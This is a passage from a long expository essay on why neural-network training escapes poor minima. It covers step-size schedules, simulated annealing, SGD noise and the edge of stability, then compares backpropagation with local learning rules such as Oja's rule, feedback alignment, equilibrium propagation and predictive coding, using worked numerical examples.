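The earlier trap disappears at every width because the skip connection can supply the linear half of the ReLU formula. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a general version for teachers whose output weights are positive and whose units' directions all lie in one plane. If both networks have a skip connection and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, there are no spurious minima where the student's output weights are all nonnegative. They conjecture that this also holds when the directions don't lie in one plane.

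AI systems did much of the work of finding these proofs. The paper explains the main ideas and leaves the full proofs to Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

The theorem about permanent traps is compatible with the experiments because it concerns whether a trap exists, while Huang and colleagues measured how often training falls into one. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their results do not establish where any training method ends up. The trap in the |x| network also exists at every width, but the share of random starts that lead to it halves with each added unit. The theorem doesn't show whether the basin of attraction of Zimmermann and colleagues' trap shrinks in the same way. We can't infer this from the counts in the table either, because their teacher is too different from Huang and colleagues'.

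### A fitness landscape with many peaks

The same distinction applies to natural selection, where the traps are local peaks of fitness. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes models, including Stuart Kauffman's, which predicted that populations on a rugged landscape could get stuck on local peaks. Whether populations get stuck in nature depends on the shape of real landscapes, and biologists can now measure small ones almost completely.

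In 2023, Papkou, Wagner and colleagues measured the fitness of every version of part of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. As *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* explains, they varied nine positions in the DNA, which code for three neighbouring building blocks of an enzyme. Each position can hold any of four letters, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 versions. They exposed the bacteria to the antibiotic trimethoprim and calculated each version's fitness from how common it was afterwards. Only 17,774 versions, or 6.8%, were viable, according to *How far can you go?*, a review of fitness landscapes.

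In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou and colleagues found many local peaks, but populations could still reach high ones through steps that each increased fitness. The review also describes a study of the same enzyme by D'Costa and colleagues, in which the effects of mutations depended heavily on one another but the global peak was still accessible from most starting sequences.

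Part of the explanation may be the number of changes available at each step. Each version in Papkou and colleagues' experiment has 27 neighbours that differ by one letter, and a peak must be fitter than all of them. If the fitness values were unrelated random numbers, one version in 28 would be a peak. With ninety positions instead of nine, the share would fall to one in 271, but there would be far more peaks in total because each added position multiplies the number of versions by four.

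This calculation doesn't include the heights of the peaks, which is why the measurements matter. They come from small parts of one enzyme under one drug, so they can't show how evolution works in general, let alone how neural networks train. But they show that a landscape can have many local peaks without trapping most searches on poor ones.

### When networks stop learning

Wide networks benefit from starting with units spread out at random, but training changes that spread. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

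Dohare and colleagues measured plasticity by recording how well the network learned each task as it arrived. With this measure, a run of harder tasks could look like a loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) instead measures how much a model can still improve on a new target with a fixed amount of training.

Researchers first attributed the problem to dormant units. If a ReLU unit's total input is negative for every training example, its output is always zero, and so is the slope of the loss with respect to each of its weights. Gradient descent then leaves the unit unchanged, even if a small change in the right direction would eventually make it useful. As more units go dormant, a wide network has fewer that can still learn. The infinite cloud of units avoids this because it still covers every possible setting after any finite time, but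 a real network has only a finite number of units.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes several remedies. One is to periodically reset the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates, because its running averages still reflect earlier tasks. Others are layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, and units with better-designed response curves.

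The same paper points out that previous work assumed abrupt changes between tasks. It found that loss of plasticity was less severe when tasks changed gradually. Blending the old task into the new one can therefore help even when the real change is sudden.

### What remains unproved for large models

No existing theorem explains why today's largest models train as well as they do. The neural tangent kernel requires enormous widths and nearly fixed features. The many-neuron limit allows features to change, but Petit and colleagues' results cover only shallow networks or a single attention layer. For attention, they train one matrix where a real transformer trains two separate factors, and they leave the two-factor case to future work.

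Wang's theorem covers transformers with many layers, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. It also assumes a fixed learning rate and gradients computed from all the data at once. Large models usually train on small batches with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, and Wang lists such methods among the open problems.

The width that Wang's theorem requires is another obstacle. If we count ten trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words) as separate examples, each with a hundred thousand possible outputs, one layer would need more than 10¹⁸ units. Large language models often have fewer weights than training tokens, so they may not even be overparameterised in the ordinary sense.

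Depth causes problems that widening a shallow network does not address. Suppose a chain of 30 weights must multiply to 1, and each starts at 0.5. The slope for each weight includes the product of the other 29, so it is about two billionths. Petit and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent can take time exponential in the depth on such chains, even from standard random starts. They also note that there is still no general theory of how finite nonlinear networks reach global minima from arbitrary starting points.

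## How larger steps and noise get past poor solutions

Extra units make poor solutions rarer by changing the landscape, but changing the steps can also help. Most guarantees for gradient descent assume steps short enough that each one lowers the loss. Longer or random steps may raise the loss at first and still lead to a lower loss later. This resembles Elster's indirect strategy, except that the process still responds only to its current position. It takes the steps that raise the loss because someone built a schedule or a source of randomness into it.

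### A long step that pays off later

Take a bowl that curves four times as sharply in one direction as in the other:

L(x, y) = ½x² + 2y²

The curvature is 1 along x and 4 along y, and the minimum is at (0, 0). A step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 4η. The best constant rate is 0.4, which multiplies x by 0.6 and y by −0.6, so 36% of the error in each direction remains after two steps. A lower rate would shrink x more slowly, and a higher one would overshoot further along y.

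Two different rates do better. A rate of 0.695 multiplies x by 0.31 and y by −1.78, so the error along the steep direction grows by 78%. A rate of 0.281 then multiplies x by 0.72 and y by −0.12, which leaves only 22% of the original error in each direction. From a start at (1, 1), the loss changes as follows:

| Learning rates | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
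| 0.695, then 0.281 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 0.12 |

David Young worked out the best rates for bowls of this kind in 1953. Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I*, explain the gain as hedging. The long step does badly only in steep directions and the short step only in shallow ones, so their worst cases never occur in the same direction. Multiplying those worst cases, 1.78 and 0.72, gives 1.28, which would wrongly imply that the pair of steps could increase the error by 28%.

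Choosing each step for its immediate benefit doesn't find the better pair either. Suppose descent starts at (4, 1) and always uses the rate that lowers the loss most along the current slope. That rate is 0.4 every time, and the loss falls from 10 to 3.6 and then 1.3. Taking the long step followed by the short one gives a higher loss after the first step, 7.1, but a lower loss after the second, 0.48.

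### Schedules with very long steps

Young's rates can fail on other convex functions, because the curvature may change from place to place. Suppose the objective is 2x² to the right of zero and ½x² to the left. From x = 1, a step of 0.695 overshoots to −1.78, where the curvature is 1 instead of 4, and the step of 0.281 brings x back only to −1.28. The error has grown by 28%, whereas the same two steps on the bowl reduced it to 22% of its starting value.

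Milder hedging still works for convex functions with curvature between 1 and 4. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) report in *Stepsize Hedging* that the best pair of rates is then 1/3 followed by 1/2. This pair guarantees that at most 33% of the error remains, compared with 36% for the constant rate. The order now matters, since taking the steps in reverse from x = 1 on the lopsided curve leaves 67% of the error.

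Altschuler and Parrilo extended this pair into a schedule of any length. In the version for convex functions with a curvature of at most 1, the learning rate at step t is

1 + (1 + √2)^(ν(t) − 1)

where ν(t) is the number of times that 2 divides t. The sequence begins 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41, 6.83. They named it the silver schedule because 1 + √2 is called the silver ratio.

The 32nd step has a rate of about 35, compared with the textbook constant rate of 1. On a bowl with curvature 1, the first 31 steps reduce the error to about 1.2% of its starting size, and the 32nd multiplies it by 34, bringing it back up to 41%. But where the slope is gentle, the 32nd step also covers a long distance that short steps would take a very long time to cross.

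With a constant rate, the guaranteed error after n steps shrinks as 1/n. *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II* (2023) proves that the silver schedule improves this to about 1/n^1.27. Cutting the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes about six times as many steps, rather than ten times as many. Nesterov's method, which adds a form of momentum to each update, achieves 1/n² and needs about three times as many.

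Later work improved the constant but not the exponent. In *Accelerated Objective Gap and Gradient Norm Convergence for Gradient Descent*, Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2024) built a schedule around the best three steps, which are 1.41, 2.41 and 1.5 instead of 1.41, 2 and 1.41. According to Altschuler and Parrilo's survey, such refinements have lowered the guaranteed error by almost a factor of three. Jeong and Hong (2026) then proved in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* that no schedule fixed in advance can beat the silver rate by more than a constant factor, even with negative steps.

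Liu and Ye (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, note that when the curvature also has a positive lower limit, the greedy method, which finds the best step along each slope, has the same order of worst-case speed as a constant rate. The silver schedule is faster in that setting, even though its step sizes are fixed in advance.

The stopping time matters, as the jump from 1.2% to 41% shows. If one endless schedule must give a good guarantee at every stopping time, the best possible exponent drops to about 1.12, according to results that Jeong and Hong cite.

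These results concern only speed, because convex functions have no poor local minima. On the earlier curve with two valleys, x⁴ − 4x² + x, a long step can also change where descent ends. Short steps from x = 2 lead to the worse minimum, near 1.35. A first step with a rate of 0.2 goes to −1.4 instead, and short steps from there lead to the global minimum. But the same long step from x = −2 goes to 1.0, which moves descent from the better valley into the worse one. To get past poor minima reliably, a method needs something that makes good valleys harder to leave than bad ones.

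### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing does this with controlled randomness. At each step it proposes a random small change and works out the resulting change in energy, Δ. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises it with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature, nearly every proposal passes. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary descent.

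The four-unit Hopfield network shows how this favours good states. Leaving a trap means raising the energy from −1.2 to 0, and leaving a global minimum means raising it from −2.8 to 0. At T = 1, the process accepts the first climb 30% of the time and the second 6%. At T = 0.2, the chances are about one in 400 and one in 1.2 million. If T stays at 0.2, the network eventually spends about 3,000 times as long in the global minima as in the traps, because it leaves the traps more easily, even though no step looks ahead.

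Cooling makes the final state more reliable, but the cooling must be slow. The standard guarantee uses the temperature

T = c / ln t

at step t. The chance of accepting a climb of height d is then t^(−d/c). If c equals 1.2, the chance of leaving the trap is 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so the process always gets out eventually. The chance of leaving a global minimum is about 1/t^2.33, which adds up to a finite number, so the process eventually stays there. If c is below 1.2, even the chances of leaving the trap have a finite sum, and the network may stay trapped forever.

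*Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm* (2023) states the general condition on cooling, in which the required constant is the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) confirms that faster cooling can leave a related process stuck away from every global minimum.

This schedule is impractical because each halving of the temperature squares the number of steps. With c = 1.2, the four-unit network reaches T = 0.2 after about 400 steps, T = 0.1 after 160,000 and T = 0.05 after 26 billion. The value 1.2 is known here only because the network is small enough to list all sixteen states. For the general case, *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives a safe constant, the largest possible energy change in one move times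 the number of moves needed to connect any two states. For the four units this is 2.8 × 4 = 11.2, and cooling to T = 0.2 would take about 2 × 10²⁴ steps.

Practitioners therefore usually lower the temperature by a fixed percentage at each step. At 1% per step, going from 1 to 0.05 takes about 300 steps. This gives up the guarantee of reaching a global minimum, which no schedule could provide quickly in general. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) finds that convergence slows exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, which is consistent with global minimization being NP-hard.

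### Noise from random batches

In neural network training, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each slope from a random batch of data, mainly because using all the data every time would take too much computation. The errors in these estimates push the weights in random directions, and researchers often compare them to the temperature in annealing. Tiny random pushes can help descent leave a saddle point, but leaving a valley requires many pushes in the same direction or one very large one.

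Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) show in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that, in the long run, SGD visits different regions about as often as an annealing process would at a fixed temperature equal to the learning rate. But the "energy" in this comparison depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the state SGD visits most may not be the global minimum.

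To see why, suppose one valley is twice as deep as another but has four times the noise variance. How hard it is to leave a valley depends roughly on its depth divided by its noise variance, so SGD leaves the deeper valley more easily. Annealing avoids this because its temperature is the same everywhere and because, unlike SGD, it checks each proposed change against the energy. The noise can also favour the global minimum. If a network fits every training example exactly at that minimum, every batch has a slope of zero there, so the noise disappears.

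The time needed is a bigger problem. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) proved matching upper and lower bounds on how long SGD takes to reach a global minimum. Both depend mainly on the hardest obstacles it must cross. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) notes that SGD with normally distributed noise takes exponentially long to leave any local minimum. If leaving takes a thousand steps at one learning rate, it takes about a million at half that rate.

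Heavy-tailed noise, which includes occasional very large jumps, can carry SGD across a wide valley wall in a single jump. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* describes a result in which such noise, with its largest jumps capped, drives SGD out of sharp minima and leaves it only in flat ones. Some measurements of language model training show heavy-tailed noise. None of this proves that batch noise takes large networks to a global minimum within an ordinary training run.

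### Training at the edge of stability

A network's loss can rise and then fall even without noise. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, the error changes sign and grows at every step, so on a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges. The cautious choice is therefore to keep the sharpness, which is the largest curvature, below 2/η.

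In 2021, Cohen and colleagues observed that when neural networks are trained on all their data at once, the sharpness rises to 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates but still falls over longer periods (summarised in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, 2026). Researchers call this the edge of stability.

A loss with two adjustable numbers shows how descent can survive there:

L(x, s) = ½ · s · x²

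The curvature along x is s, which descent also changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swings in x grow while s is above the threshold of 20. Descent starts at x = 0.5 and s = 21. Each step flips the sign of x and at first increases its size by about 10%, but it also lowers s by 0.05x². After about 16 steps, x has grown to nearly 1.6 and s has dropped below 20. The swings then die away, and s ends near 18.8. The loss climbs from 2.6 to about 25 before falling towards zero.

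*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) credits Damian and colleagues with identifying this mechanism, called self-stabilisation, in real networks. Rapid swings along the sharpest direction produce a slow drift towards flatter regions, and further training pushes the sharpness back up. *Edge Flow* (2026) models both effects together and reproduces the spikes in the loss. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness rises to the threshold only if it starts below the level where it would stabilise and the effective learning rate lets it grow.

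Large steps therefore select for flat minima, which may not have the lowest loss. On the curve with two valleys, the curvature is about 18 at the global minimum and 13.8 at the worse one. With a learning rate of 0.12, the threshold is 16.7, so descent can settle at the worse minimum, but in the better valley it bounces between about −1.22 and −1.64 forever. *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that researchers have linked flat minima to better performance on new data, but that is a separate benefit from reaching the lowest training loss.

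### Why a high learning rate looks worse until it falls

Even while bouncing in the better valley, descent has a loss of about −5.0 to −5.2, far below the −2.62 of the worse minimum. Reducing the learning rate then lets it settle at −5.44. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) propose in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that something similar happens when language models are trained. The schedule they studied raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run, and then lowers it quickly. During the constant phase the loss stays higher than under other schedules, but it drops sharply at the end and often finishes lower.

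They picture the landscape as a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Noise makes the weights bounce between the hillsides while they drift downstream. In a simple version, where the river has a slope of 1, the average loss after t steps is about

aη − ηt

The first term is the height of the bouncing, where the noise determines a, and the second is progress along the river. Suppose a is 200. After 100 steps, the loss is about 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 1 with a rate of 0.01, but the run with the higher rate has moved ten times as far along the river. Lowering that run's rate to 0.01 shrinks the bouncing term from 20 to 2, and its loss falls to about −8.

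Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a small GPT-2 language model. They took two snapshots, 5 billion training tokens apart, while the learning rate was constant, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite hillsides. Between two snapshots taken while the learning rate was falling, the loss decreased smoothly. These results support the picture, but each test examined only one line through a landscape with 124 million dimensions. Their proof for noisy training also assumes a straight river with no noise along it.

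They suggest that the steep hillsides come from uncertain predictions. In a toy language where each city has its own mix of residents' names, the sharpness for a city is one minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. This is zero if everyone has the same name and 0.5 if residents are split evenly between two names. Facts with one right answer therefore lie along the river, where a high learning rate speeds up learning, while ambiguous cases need a low rate at the end of training.

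### Learning rates tuned for immediate gain

The same trade-off causes the short-horizon bias described earlier, in which a learning rate tuned for quick results ends up too low. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu and colleagues measured this bias over 250 steps on a noisy, bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 dimensions. The schedule tuned for the final loss began lowering the rate only after about 50 steps and ended with a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule ended at 63.86, which was worse than the best fixed schedule's 42.19.

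Looking a little further ahead wasn't enough. Wu and colleagues also tuned two schedules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, scoring one after 100 steps and the other after 20,000. They then ran both for 20,000 steps. The schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times higher, though the gap in misread digits was smaller.

In another experiment, they adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and it soon fell so low that progress nearly stopped. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from the forecast, but made the rate so high that training became unstable.

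### Where the foresight comes from

A process following the silver schedule takes its 32nd step at a rate of 35 whether or not there is lower ground ahead. An investor who gives up consumption now can cancel the plan if the expected return vanishes, and this ability makes the plan a strategy in Elster's sense. The schedule can't respond in this way, so any foresight belongs to whoever designed it.

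The designer's foresight is limited too. Altschuler and Parrilo knew how sharply the functions could curve, but not where any particular minimum lay. The guarantee for annealing requires a limit on the height of the barriers, which is information about the whole landscape that can't be learned from any single step. At the edge of stability, an engineer chooses the learning rate, but nobody plans the individual spikes in the loss, which result from the update rule.

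A designer doesn't have to predict which schedule will work. Wu and colleagues found their long-horizon schedules by gradient descent on the schedule's settings, training the network from scratch each time and scoring the result at the end. Each change to the settings was a small step judged by its immediate effect, but that effect was the outcome of an entire training run. The outer process could therefore find schedules that sacrificed early progress without predicting anything, because it used the results of completed runs. People still had to decide to score the runs after 20,000 steps instead of 100.

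## How a single connection learns what the whole network needs

Schedules and noise modify a gradient that the training program has already computed. A network's gradient has one entry for every connection, and each entry depends on how the rest of the network uses that connection's signal. Credit assignment means working out how much each connection contributed to the whole network's error.

Some useful learning needs no credit assignment, because the activity at a connection's own two ends is enough.

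### What a connection can learn from its own two ends

Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the inputs vary independently around zero, with variances of 4 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, Hebb's rule on average multiplies w₁ by 1.04 and w₂ by 1.01 at each step. Eventually w₁ becomes much larger than w₂, so the unit responds mainly to the input that varies more. But both weights grow without limit, and after 1,000 steps w₁ is about 10¹⁷ times its original size.

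In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that prevents this:

Δwⱼ = η(y·xⱼ − y²·wⱼ)

The new term shrinks each weight in proportion to its size and to the square of the unit's output. The rule is still local in the network, since the input, the output and the weight are all available at the connection. If S = 4w₁² + w₂² is the variance of the output, the average changes are

Δw₁ = η·w₁(4 − S)  and  Δw₂ = η·w₂(1 − S)

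The first bracket is always larger by 3, so w₂ shrinks relative to w₁ by about 3% a step. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.5), w₂ is about 1% of w₁ after 200 steps. Once w₂ is negligible, w₁ grows if it is below 1 and shrinks if above 1, so the weights settle at (1, 0).

If the inputs are correlated, the same argument applies along the directions in which they vary most and least, and the weights settle on the direction of greatest variance. This is a global optimum because no other weight vector of the same length gives the output a higher variance, and no other single weighted sum allows a more accurate reconstruction of the inputs.

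A local rule can reach this optimum because no other point traps it. The average change is also zero at (0, 1), but any small nonzero w₁ grows by 3% a step near that point, so it acts as a saddle. The rule also escapes (0, 0), because both weights grow near it. Like the results on gradient descent, this requires small steps and a start that isn't exactly on the line w₁ = 0.

Several units that follow Oja's rule on the same inputs will learn the same direction, making all but one of them redundant. Sanger's rule fixes this by ordering the units and subtracting from each unit's input what the earlier units already account for. However, as Nimmo and Mondragón point out in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), the subtraction uses the weights and outputs of other units, so the rule is no longer local.

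The neuroscientists Cengiz Pehlevan and Dmitri Chklovskii approached the problem from the other end. They started with an objective for a whole layer and derived local rules from it. Their objective asks that inputs which resemble each other produce outputs which resemble each other. For every pair of examples s and t, it compares the similarity of the two inputs with the similarity of the two outputs:

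Σₛ Σₜ (xₛ·xₜ − yₛ·yₜ)²

This looks far from local, because it compares examples that may occur months apart. But multiplying out the square and regrouping gives

constant − 2 Σᵢⱼ (Σₜ yᵢxⱼ)² + Σᵢⱼ (Σₜ yᵢyⱼ)²

Each inner sum now involves just two units, so a connection between them can keep a running total of it. Lowering the objective means strengthening the correlations between inputs and outputs and weakening those between different outputs. Hebb's rule does the first, and inhibitory connections between the output units do the second by growing stronger when two units are active together. The units therefore spread out over the directions of greatest variance, although no connection receives the value of the objective.

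Local rules can also work in networks with loops. In *Hebbian learning of recurrent connections*, Galtier, Faugeras and Bressloff (2012) studied a Hopfield-type network whose connections change slowly while it receives outside inputs, whereas the earlier experiments on Hebbian learning used states that the network reached on its own. On average, the weights in the 2012 study follow an energy function and always converge. The final weights reflect the correlations among all the inputs, although every change used only local activity.

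### Where Hebb's rule goes wrong

These rules summarise the inputs, but none of them involves a right answer. The earlier chain of two connections shows what happens when there is one. Its output is

y = w₂ · w₁ · x

with x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2 as before, but the target is now 1. The middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is −1, so it needs to rise by 2. Both ends of the first connection have positive activity, so Hebb's rule raises w₁. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.55 and the output falls to −1.1. The change has made the error worse.

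The loss is again half the squared error, so its slope with respect to w₁ is

(y − 1) · w₂ · x = (−2) · (−2) · 1 = 4

So w₁ should go down, but the first connection has no access to the output error or to w₂.

Backpropagation computes the slopes in two passes. The forward pass computes and stores the activities, 0.5 and −1. The backward pass starts with the output error, −2. Multiplying this error by the middle unit's activity gives the slope for w₂, −1. Multiplying the error by w₂ gives the middle unit's error signal, 4, and multiplying that by the input gives the slope for w₁, also 4. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 changes w₁ to 0.1 and w₂ to −1.9. The output rises to −0.19, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.71.

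In a larger network, each unit adds up the shares coming back from all the units it feeds. It then multiplies the total by the slope of its own response, which for a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Each layer reuses the result from the layer above, so a single backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Nudging one weight at a time and measuring the change in the loss would need a separate forward pass for each weight.

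It is hard to see how a brain could do this. Synapses carry signals in one direction, but the backward pass needs the same weights in reverse, which Nimmo and Mondragón call the weight transport problem. Updates must also wait for both passes to finish, and neurons don't show that kind of coordination.

### Why a deep network needs a channel back from its outputs

Baldi and Sadowski argue that even a cleverer local rule usually cannot avoid sending information back. They consider layered networks in which the target is available only at the output layer. For every other connection, the rule can use only the connection's own weight and the activity at its two ends, combined in any way.

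Suppose the two inputs from the Oja example feed a single middle unit, which feeds the output. If the target is x₁, Oja's rule works perfectly, because the middle unit carries x₁. If the target is x₂, the middle unit still carries x₁, and the output can do no better than a constant 0. A different local rule might make the middle unit carry x₂ instead, but it would then fail when the target is x₁. Changing the target doesn't change the inputs, so it can't affect what such a rule does to the middle unit.

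Baldi and Sadowski's general argument has the same form. At an optimum, the slope for every weight is zero, and the slope for a deep weight depends on the targets. The best deep weights therefore depend on the targets too, but local rules produce deep weights that depend only on the inputs. The two can agree only in special cases, such as when the output layer alone can fit the data. Baldi and Sadowski acknowledge that their claim is not a strict theorem because it is qualified with "in most cases".

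They conclude that any physical system that can reach an optimum must contain a channel that carries information about the targets back to the deep connections. This channel might be the forward connections used in reverse, perhaps with a slower chemical signal, or a separate set of connections.

Baldi and Sadowski then compare several channels by their cost and by how useful the resulting step is. In the table, W is the number of weights, N is the number of units, and the last column gives the drop in error relative to an equally long step down the exact gradient:

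| Method | Passes through the network | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge all the weights once and keep the nudge if the error falls | 1 | about 1/√W |
| Nudge all the weights K times and combine the nudges according to the change in error | K | about √(K/W) |
| Nudge each weight in turn | W | 1 |
| Nudge each unit's activity in turn | N | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |

With a million weights, a step based on a hundred random nudges is about 1% as useful as the gradient step. Backpropagation is at least as good as the alternatives on both measures. Baldi and Sadowski give this as the reason nobody had found anything better.

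Their estimates are rough, and they count operations on an ordinary digital computer. The resources required change if many trials can run at once or if a physical process does some of the computation directly. Most substitutes for backpropagation rely on one of these two possibilities or use an approximate gradient.

### Sending the error back through random weights

The simplest substitute removes only the need for matching weights. In *Random Synaptic Feedback Weights Support Error Backpropagation for Deep Learning* (2016), Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the output error to the deeper layers through separate connections with fixed random weights. Each deep connection receives a mixture of the output errors, but the mixture doesn't depend on how that connection affects the output.

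In the chain, a fixed number b takes the place of w₂ in the backward pass. If b is −1, the first weight moves in the right direction, only more slowly. If b is 1, it moves the wrong way, and it seems that learning must fail. With a learning rate of 0.1, this is what happens:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 1.20 | −1.49 | −1.78 |
| 6 | 1.98 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
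| 8 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The output gets worse for three steps and then recovers. While the error stays negative, the wrong feedback increases w₁, which raises the middle unit's activity. The second connection gets the correct update, which is proportional to that activity, so w₂ rises faster and faster until it is positive. The forward weights have then adapted to the feedback weights, and because w₂ has the same sign as b, the feedback is now correct.

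The loss has to rise before it can fall, as with a long step in a schedule, and nothing in the process predicts the recovery. Baldi and Sadowski say convergence is easy to prove for a network with one hidden layer and one output if the feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights. They found it unclear how such feedback could guide individual weights so well in larger networks.

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested random feedback and a method that sends back target activities instead of errors. Both did reasonably well on handwritten digits but fell far behind backpropagation on a harder problem, classifying photographs from the large ImageNet collection. For several years, this was the standard evidence that biologically plausible learning would not scale.

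### Letting the whole network settle

A Hopfield network's units respond only to their neighbours, yet a change in one place can spread to all the others as the network settles. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, uses this spread as the feedback channel. The network has symmetric weights and units with continuous values. It first settles with only the input held fixed. Then a weak force of strength β pulls the output towards the target, and the network settles again. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference:

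Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β) · (sᵢsⱼ with the pull − sᵢsⱼ without it)

This is Hebb's rule applied to the second state minus Hebb's rule applied to the first. The change to each connection depends only on the activity of the two units it joins, at two different times.

For a very weak pull, the update follows the exact gradient of the output error. To see why, let F be the energy of the settled network plus β times the output error. If β changes slightly, F changes in proportion to the output error. If wᵢⱼ changes slightly, F changes in proportion to −sᵢsⱼ, because the energy contains the term −wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. (The units also move a little, but at a minimum this has no first-order effect.) Taking both slopes of F gives the same answer in either order, so

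slope of the output error with respect to wᵢⱼ = slope of −sᵢsⱼ with respect to β

The two settled states measure the right-hand side. Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network with random units, learn by a similar subtraction. Baldi and Sadowski point out that this is consistent with their argument, because the ordinary connections act as the feedback channel while the network settles.

Predictive coding also lets the network settle, but it holds the output at the target instead of pulling it gently. The energy measures how far each layer's activity is from what the layer below predicts. For the chain, with z as the middle unit's activity,

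F = ½(z − w₁x)² + ½(1 − w₂z)²

The forward pass alone would set z to 0.5. With the output held at 1, z settles at −0.3, a compromise between the two terms. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. The mismatch at the middle unit is −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, so w₁ falls, as it should. The mismatch that reaches the first connection already reflects the output error and the value of w₂, because both affected where z settled.

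The slope for w₁ is now 0.8, compared with 4 for backpropagation. At the settled state, F equals the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w₂² (here 5), so the two methods nearly agree when w₂ is small.

The two methods differ more on the second weight. Backpropagation raises w₂, while predictive coding lowers it slightly because the middle unit's activity has changed sign. This makes predictive coding less likely to overshoot when the steps are large. With a learning rate of 1, it changes the weights to −0.3 and −2.12, and the next output is 0.64. Backpropagation at the same rate changes them to −3.5 and −1, and the output overshoots to 3.5. Backpropagation would do fine at a lower rate.

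In *Inferring Neural Activity before Plasticity* (2024), Yuhang Song and colleagues focus on the order in which activities and weights change. In predictive coding, the activities first move to roughly where they should be after learning, and the weights then change to support them. Song and colleagues argue that this disturbs earlier learning less than backpropagation does and describes the brain better.

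Until recently, predictive coding worked only in fairly shallow networks. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) found two reasons in *μPC*. One is that the initial activities shrink towards zero or grow very large as they pass through many layers. The other is that settling, which is gradient descent on the activities, becomes very slow in wider and deeper networks because their energy curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, and this problem gets worse during training.

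They fixed only the first problem, by scaling each layer's signals according to the network's width and depth. This let them train networks of up to 128 layers, which they believe no local method had done before. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in five passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, in fewer than fifteen. Learning rates tuned on 8 layers also worked on 128, so the deeper network, which takes more compute to train, needed no separate tuning.

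Both datasets are easy, and small networks routinely exceed 98% on MNIST with backpropagation. The result therefore shows that predictive coding can now learn in deep networks, but not that it can use depth for anything difficult. The method is also slow, because the networks took as many settling steps as they had hidden layers. With only one step they did worse, especially the deeper ones.

Innocenti and colleagues considered whether their method works because it computes the same gradients as backpropagation. They proved that the gradients match in a linear network that is much wider than it is deep, where the scaling makes the loss and the settled energy equal. But the match needed a width of about 32 times the depth, and it weakened during training. Their deepest networks still learned even though they were only four times as wide as they were deep, and nobody has yet explained why.

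### Training each layer on its own

Another approach gives each layer its own objective, so no error has to pass between layers. In the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns to be highly active on real examples and inactive on fake ones. If a layer's activity is measured as the sum of its ReLU units' squared outputs, the slope of that activity with respect to the weight from input xⱼ to output yᵢ is 2·yᵢ·xⱼ. The update therefore follows Hebb's rule for real examples and reverses it for fake ones, scaled by a factor that depends on the layer's total activity. Each connection receives only that factor, whether the example is real, and the activity at its two ends.

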